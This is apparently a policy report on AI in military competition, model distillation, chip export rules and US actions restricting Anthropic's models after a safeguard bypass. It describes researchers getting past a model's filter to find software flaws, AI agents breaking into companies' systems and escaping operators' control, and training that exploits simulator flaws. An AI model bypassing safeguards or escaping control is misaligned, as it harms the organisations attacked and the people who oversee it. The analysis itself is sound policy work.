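The evidence of superhuman skill is strongest in drone racing, because the drones were real, the opponents were among the best in the world, and a second team repeated the success. The 5–0 dogfight result is weaker evidence, since a program only as good as the pilot would win all five rounds about once in 32 attempts.

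Militaries have moved on to larger trials. In 2025 Saab and the German company Helsing let an AI program fly a Gripen fighter, with a pilot aboard, in mock long-range missile combat. By the end of that year the US Air Force was flight-testing two types of uncrewed fighter meant to accompany crewed jets. Neither programme has publicly shown that AI would beat good pilots in a real battle.

### Why winning in a simulator is different from fighting well

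The 2020 simulator gave the program its opponent's position. A real pilot has to work that out from radar, eyesight and reports from other aircraft while the enemy jams signals and releases decoys. Neither side had missiles, though modern fighters usually shoot each other down from far beyond the range of guns. The program also tended to make head-on gun attacks. Air Force training rules forbid these because the aircraft might collide, but a simulated collision does no real damage.

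A program that practises millions of times in a simulator may also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated jet turns slightly too tightly, the program may build its tactics on turns that a real jet cannot make. Engineers working on the X-62A changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, which suggests how much work remained after the simulated victory.

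Fighting well also means deciding what not to attack, and speed can increase the number of mistakes. In 2024 a soldier told Bloomberg that he could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with the army's Maven software, compared with 30 without it. If the software were right 60% of the time and nobody corrected it, 80 decisions would produce 48 correct ones and 32 mistakes. A person making 30 decisions with 84% accuracy would get about 25 right and 5 wrong. The faster method would find nearly twice as many real targets but make more than six times as many mistakes. In practice people do check the software's output, and image recognition has improved since 2024, but a tired officer approving more than one target a minute is unlikely to catch many mistakes.

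Mitre argues that adopting a technology widely has historically mattered more than inventing it. Britain put the first tanks into battle in 1916, but Germany made better use of them in 1940. If cheap drones can fly as well as champion pilots, the advantage may go to whichever country can build the most of them. A military also needs dependable access to the software, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic put that access in doubt.

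### How a lead erodes

A country whose companies build the best models can lose its lead if rivals do their own research, download open-weight models, steal a model or the plans for one, or train their own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation.

In the best-known prosecution for AI theft, an American jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential documents about the company's AI chips and supercomputers for the benefit of China. The documents would help a rival build a data centre, but they did not contain a finished model. A model's weights would be more valuable to steal because they give the most complete copy.

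Developers distil a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training their own model to give similar answers, without ever seeing the original's parameters. The answers are most useful when they include the reasoning, because the new model can then learn how to approach a problem as well as what to conclude. Companies routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models, but most forbid competitors from distilling them.

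The US government accuses Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies believe these companies have extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They also consider DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the value of the data.

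Anthropic had earlier counted more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts that generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. That is about 670 exchanges per account, so a company looking at one account at a time might notice nothing. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists better clues, such as accounts that never go idle or that behave in a coordinated way. The agencies also recommend secretly giving suspected accounts worse answers. This could harm honest customers who are wrongly suspected, because they would not know that their answers had become less reliable.

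The advisory has stronger evidence that copying happened than that copying explains China's progress. It names GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Both American models came out in the second half of 2025, after the first versions of R1 and V3, so they could have contributed only to later updates. The advisory also reports that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when Moonshot announced K3, and was offline for part of that time, so it probably influenced only the last stage of training.

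American companies have also done this to each other. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. China's foreign ministry called the American accusation "slander" when the White House first made it in April, according to 4o4 AI's *US accuses China of industrial-scale AI theft, China says it's slander*, which cites Ars Technica.

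### How far behind are the followers?

The size of the gap depends on the skill. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that K3 scored close to Fable 5 on popular tests but lagged far behind the leaders in hacking and mathematics. In the joint British and American tests that NIST published, K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Forkast (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models.

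The hacking gap may be wide partly because a distilled model can learn only from the answers it gets. Fable 5's safeguards block many hacking requests, which leaves fewer answers to train a copy on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests.

Estimates of the lag in months are fairly consistent. Epoch AI found in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and CyberScoop estimated a lag of six to eight months for open-source models. CSIS reports that most assessments expect China to match the new American hacking models in slightly less than a year, if it has not done so already. The lag may be much longer than the seven-month average in hacking, as K3 shows, or shorter in skills that are easy to copy.

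Moonshot has since tried to limit the hacking skill its models spread by removing attack-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October. On Moonshot's own hacking test, the model scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtering doubled the failure rate, but the model still far outscored its predecessor, which got 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. General progress in programming therefore added far more hacking ability than the filtering removed.

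Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so a skilled user could try to restore the missing ability with extra training. The filtering is still worth doing because it makes misuse slower and more expensive for people who can't do that training. It also shows that at least one Chinese company does not want to release the most dangerous model it can make. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

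### The November rule on renting chips

Chinese companies cannot freely buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they have been able to rent time on them abroad. On 19 November 2026 a US Commerce Department rule extended export controls to this remote use. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers companies based in Macau and other restricted countries, and foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in any of these places, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

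The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Each H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 750 at full capacity would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the number that triggered reporting under Biden's order. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power for experiments and small models, but not enough to train a leading model quickly, and it cannot avoid the limit by dividing one job among linked data centres.

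The rule applies to chips already installed abroad. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that data centres already providing more than the permitted amount have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Suppliers must ask about a data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

The rule may face a legal challenge. The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power did not count as an export, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that supporting the bill seems to imply the department needed a new law to regulate such access.

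If the rule holds, it may slow Chinese developers considerably. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely. But models that are already public would remain available, and developers can distill a model through an ordinary customer account without renting the chips that run it. The rule also gives China another reason to develop its own chips.

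### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

Mitre's third problem is that AI could act as a "malicious mentor" to people with little expertise. The best public evidence of an active terrorist group using AI in this way concerns conventional fighting. Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. Her study, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, found that both of the group's main factions used AI to get help with weapons, plan tactics, keep operations secret and review past missions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

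The armed groups used ordinary commercial products, which Small Wars Journal (2026) lists as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Juelich said that the groups had dedicated AI units and organised training in how to use chatbots (eNCA, *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*). One former fighter explained the attraction to her: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy" (Washington Examiner, *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026).

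The interviews are good evidence that the groups used AI but weaker evidence that it made them more dangerous. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* describes a former member who said his faction learned from AI-assisted analysis to send smaller, better-coordinated units into battle. The fighters might have learned that from their losses anyway. People who have left an armed group may also exaggerate its sophistication or play down their own part, and there was no similar group without AI to compare them with.

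Still, the factions had used AI since 2023, when models were far less capable than they are now. A model could help them by providing knowledge their commanders lacked, even if it did not surpass military experts. Limiting access to frontier models would probably do little to prevent this kind of help, because older and open-weight models can also provide it.

### When nobody knows who attacked

An AI system that acts outside its operators' control, Mitre's fourth problem, is more dangerous between rival states because the victim may mistake its actions for a deliberate attack by the other side. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had broken in, but as a private company it could wait to find out. If the agents had entered a Chinese air-defence network during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese commanders might have assumed that an American attack had begun.

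Washington could tell the other government that the intrusion was an accident, but a government planning a real attack would offer the same excuse. The two countries' militaries would need a telephone line and a way to exchange technical evidence quickly. They would also need the AI system's operators to notice an escape within hours, and OpenAI's record does not give much confidence that operators would.

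### Must a state race because its rival will?

The argument for developing these systems quickly begins with the risk of a first strike. If one country will eventually have AI that can break into any network, its rival would rather have it first, or at least soon enough to repair its own systems. The leader can also use its best models for defence while others are still building theirs. A country that slows down alone may lose these advantages without making anyone safer, because the dangerous model would still exist elsewhere.

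According to CSIS, the Trump administration sees competition with China as inevitable and existential, and speed as essential to winning it. CSIS adds that this view "has not been substantiated" and that even some large technology companies do not share it. The case for speed depends on how bad falling behind would be compared with the disasters that racing makes more likely.

Suppose racing cuts a country's chance of falling dangerously behind from 50% to 20%, but raises the chance of a disaster for both sides, such as a war or loss of control, from 2% to 10%. Racing then lowers the first risk by 30 percentage points and raises the second by 8, so it is worthwhile only if the disaster would be less than 3.75 times as bad as falling behind. On these figures, a government that expects to catch up in seven months should not race, but one that thinks falling behind would mean permanent defeat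 may decide to.

The case for developing AI quickly is weaker still because models are easy to copy. When an American company releases a stronger model, it also gives Chinese developers a better model to distil. A lead is worth more if the company can keep the model secret, but then most defenders cannot use it, and its existence may frighten China more.

Mitre stresses that states react to what they believe a rival can do, which may be wrong. The announcement of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how such a mistake could happen. On the day it came out, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) concluded that America's lead was "shrinking by the month", though it cautioned that early test results might overstate the model's reliability. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) called K3 a "Mythos-level" model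 and said the news might lead Washington either to loosen controls on American companies or to try harder to cripple China's. A week later, the government tests found K3 far behind in hacking, the skill that had made Mythos alarming.

Something similar happened in the Cold War. Around 1960, many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States expanded its own arsenal. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles.

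The Chinese government says it does not want a race. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, it called on countries to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" through AI. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

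These statements suit a country that is behind and wants access to American chips. China's 2017 national plan aimed to make it the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its military is preparing for what it calls "intelligentised" warfare. In October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own, which would ban the export of AI technology that generates malware and restrict that of AI tools that find software flaws, according to The Indian Express. In February 2026 China and the United States declined to sign a declaration on the responsible military use of AI that 35 countries supported.

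None of this proves that China would race regardless of what the United States did. If both governments would rather race whatever the other does, no agreement between them will last. But if each would hold back as long as the other did, they mainly need a way to check that the other is holding back. Satellites can spot large data centres, and the November rule already requires chip suppliers to ask who uses the centres they supply. Neither would show whether a data centre was training a weapon or a translation program, and inspectors who could find out would also be in a good position to steal the model. Until someone finds a way to inspect without risking theft, Mitre's advice to plan for a Chinese lead is sensible even for a government that hopes to avoid a race.

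## What have governments done when they judged a model too dangerous?

A government can try to keep a dangerous model from its rivals by stopping its own companies from offering it. The United States did this openly once in 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models three days after their release. Otherwise, officials have relied on requests, private reviews and voluntary promises, though a December news report suggests they have blocked more models than the public knows about.

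### The earlier dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Trump administration when the Commerce Department acted. The company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a "supply chain risk", a label MeriTalk associates with threats from foreign countries.

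Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, with opposite results. In the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, hearing a case about a different rule, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would stop the model from doing work the military needed. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought only its conduct mattered. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but it does not bar other federal agencies from using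 it.

In that dispute, officials complained that Anthropic's models had too many restrictions. In June, they complained that one had too few.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters that blocked many hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

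On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The White House gave the company 90 minutes to comply, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide.

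Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. He also said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the government had reluctantly used export control as a last resort.

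Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had described the bypass only verbally, and the flaws the bypass revealed were minor and already known. The company had said at launch that no developer could make a model impossible to trick. It had tried instead to make each trick narrow or difficult to find, and to watch for misuse. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one.

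More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic within two days, and more than 125 had signed by 16 June. They included Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the NSA, and Bruce Schneier, who had harshly criticized Project Glasswing. The signatories objected that the government had taken the best models away from the people defending computer systems.

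### Was the bypass dangerous enough?

The public evidence mostly favours Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws. The researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, a Chinese intelligence service could get anything it gained from this bypass from a Chinese model instead.

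Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which was losing customers while the models were offline. The government has not published its own evidence, but Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Officials could not have known all of this on 12 June. When someone finds a way past a safeguard, experts need time to check whether the same method unlocks more dangerous abilities, and a pause of a few days while they do so is easy to defend. It is harder to explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which went only to selected defenders and did not depend on the safeguard that Amazon's researchers had got past.

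The order looked worse because it might have been politically motivated. Rozenshtein notes reports that officials did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skill, and Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Neither the reports nor Hegseth's reaction shows why Lutnick acted, and the quick settlement is some evidence that he did not want to ruin the company. But he never published a standard, so nobody can check whether he would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

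### Is using a model remotely an export?

American export law covers information as well as goods. Under its "deemed export" rule, an engineer in California who shares controlled technology with a French colleague is treated as having exported it to France. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

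Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The second lets the department require a licence where an export might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepts that public reports of the models' hacking ability gave some factual basis for fearing this. But it found no precedent for using the second power to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

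The main doubt is whether Anthropic exported anything. A customer in Paris types a request and gets an answer, but the model's parameters never leave Anthropic's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export. That advice counts against the letter, as it does against the November rule on renting chips. So does the bill on remote access, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026.

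Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the rules on deemed exports in more detail. For foreigners inside the United States, the department has to show a "release" of technology, and it stated in 2016 that potential access alone is not one. Under its rules, giving a foreigner a program's source code, the instructions that programmers write, can be a deemed export, but giving them the finished program that a computer runs is not, although a skilled person can work out much of the source code from it with a lot of effort.

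That comparison weakens what may be the government's best argument, that a rival with ordinary access could distil the model and so eventually get the technology itself. If a program is not a controlled release just because someone could reverse-engineer it, it is hard to see why a model should be one just because someone could distil it.

Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that some answers, such as information needed to build a cyber weapon, are themselves controlled technology. Answers clearly do reach the user, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. The department's 2009 advice also poses a problem for this argument. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the advice says a cloud company is not the exporter when a customer uses its computers to create technology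 and then downloads it. The department could reply that Anthropic supplies the expertise as well as the computers.

The government's case for cutting off foreign employees is strongest for those who can directly access the model's parameters, but doing so could remove some of the people needed to repair a safeguard.

No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, which represented the company. The November rule rests on a similar claim of authority over remote access, so a court may still have to decide.

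### How the models came back

Fortune (2026) reports that on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, to "certain trusted partners", but his letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Restoring the more dangerous version first makes sense if the government's main concern was who could use the models, because Anthropic knew who the partners were but could not identify most of Fable 5's users.

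Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. A user could keep trying, but Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to lack the detail an attacker would need, and repeated attempts should attract attention. The new filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

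Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with officials on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick set no criteria for restoring them and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or appeal.

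Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He told members that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and that he did not need the State, Defense and Energy departments to approve it. Members of both parties were uneasy about the department's methods, according to S&P Global (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the department's policies before paying for more enforcement.

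The episode led Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to begin drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The draft scale rates a bypass by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the bypass Amazon found would score low on at least the first two. If officials and companies had already agreed on such a scale, they could have debated the bypass's score before anyone shut down a model.

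### The voluntary framework in practice

Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed ten days before Lutnick's letter, invites companies to show their most capable models to the government before release and rules out using that process as a licensing system. The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is an example of how the process worked. At the government's request, OpenAI released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to give everyone access that day. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

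*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI could hardly have refused after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Kessler's testimony supports that interpretation. When a congressman asked how the government could be sure the next company would cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" to limit their models.

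Officials finished the written AI review framework in August, but it was still secret in mid-October. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that they had previewed it for selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. A large company that has read the rules can prepare for them during training, but a small one may not learn of them until an official calls. More than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

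A Semafor commentary, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, is less critical, comparing AI testing to aviation in the 1920s, when nobody yet knew how to certify an aircraft as safe. It argues that the review mainly gives the government an early look at new hacking abilities, which the government has good reason to keep private. That justifies keeping the test results secret, but it doesn't justify concealing how long a review lasts or the rules for choosing partners.

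About 100 organisations had early access to restricted models by August, and De Mooy could find no published criteria for choosing them. She notes a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, although CAISI's results for the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared in July. She proposes that a model go on sale automatically when its review period ends, unless officials identify a legal power to stop the sale and explain their reasons in writing.

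In December, VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and sometimes delays their release. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory system but broadly approved of the cooperation behind it.

If his report is accurate, the government has used its influence much more often than the Anthropic case suggests. But he did not name the models, the companies or the reasons, and his total may include Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A rejection might mean that the NSA prevented a disaster, or that a company accepted a mistaken test result because arguing would have cost more than waiting. Outsiders cannot tell which, including competitors trying to judge whether a similar model would pass.

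### The White House accord

By September, AI agents had broken into several companies' systems during tests, and officials wanted assurances about how developers controlled their models. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control:

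- The company monitors its models during training and use for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and stops them from entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor checks it again.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the internal team and the auditor.

Trump called this "self-policing". The accord has no penalties and suggests only that turning its terms into law may make sense "over time". Joe Biden obtained voluntary safety promises from AI companies in 2023, but this accord gives more detail about who inside a company must check whom.

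On 4 October, Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and government personnel director Scott Kupor. They have 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

The task force met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards in place, and its board committee should have met to review compliance.

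These dates make the promises easier to check, since an outsider can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards exist, and each company will choose and pay its own auditor. An auditor who reports that a model is unsafe might persuade the board to stop its release, but the accord does not require the board to stop it. Signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, which could expose them to claims of collusion. Private plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development.

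### What European and state law can compel

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model, and order a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The Act does not require a company to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

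California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They also may not punish employees who warn of dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

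Neither state can stop a release because it thinks a model is too dangerous. California could have fined Anthropic for breaking its published safety policy, but not for releasing Fable 5 with a safeguard that Amazon's researchers could get past. But states are starting to add outside checks. Crowell & Moring notes that Illinois now requires safety audits and that California passed laws in October to set up a process for approving AI auditors.

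### Comparing the tools

Governments and companies have four main ways to hold back a dangerous model. In the table, "mandatory testing" means a law that requires a model to pass outside tests before release. None of these jurisdictions yet has such a law for frontier models.

| Tool | Speed | Legal footing | Openness | Risk of political abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | Days to weeks for each model | The June order gives no power to compel | Framework and results secret | High while officials can favour companies unseen |
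| Export-control letter | Hours | Doubtful for remote access | Private letter, which Bloomberg later published | High, since it targets one company with no set appeal |
| Mandatory testing | Possibly years to pass a law, then weeks for each model | Strong once a legislature acts | Legislators can require published rules and reasons | Lower if courts can review decisions |
| Company self-restraint | Immediate | Needs no new law | Whatever the company chooses to publish | Low, but commercial pressure is strong |

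A company's self-restraint can work well for a while. In April, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public without being ordered to, which gave software companies time to fix thousands of flaws. But one company's restraint does not bind its competitors, and it may weaken when the company runs short of money.

An export-control letter works within hours, which makes it useful in a real emergency but also easy to misuse. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the secrecy would make it hard to discover. War on the Rocks argues that unpredictable shutdowns also push foreign customers towards Chinese models, which are nearly as good and which Washington cannot turn off.

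Mandatory testing is slow to set up, but it would give officials a reason to act other than a private complaint. Third Way, a centrist think tank, wants defenders of critical infrastructure to get new models first, and wants any decision to block a model to expire after a set time. The Center for American Progress would keep an emergency power alongside the tests, but require officials to disclose its use and let courts review it. That combination looks better than any single tool in the table, because a government could still act within a day but would soon have to justify the decision to a judge. Kessler, however, told Congress that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

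### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in June, days before Lutnick's letter, that the government should be able to block a model that outside testers found unacceptably dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he went further and proposed a law requiring frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training as well as releases. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

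Sacks, who still advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios article from December 2026. The term describes an industry shaping regulation to benefit itself, often by making it too expensive for newcomers to compete. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic already employs large testing teams, and smaller companies would find compliance harder to afford. If it cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it, while one with $100 million would spend half.

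Legislators could reduce that advantage by applying the law only to models above a published level of ability or computing power, which would exempt most small companies. The present system also favors large developers, since the largest have seen the secret framework and most small ones have not. Amodei's plan would also burden Anthropic, including with a power to stop its training that the company could not negotiate away in private.

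Another objection to the waiting period is that China would catch up. If each wait delayed the next American model by 90 days and Chinese developers kept their pace, three waits would eliminate the average American lead of about seven months. The real loss would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working during each wait, though without the new model's help, and Chinese companies that learn from American models would have fewer advances to copy. Still, the length of the wait matters, and Amodei's plan would be easier to defend if Chinese developers accepted a similar rule.
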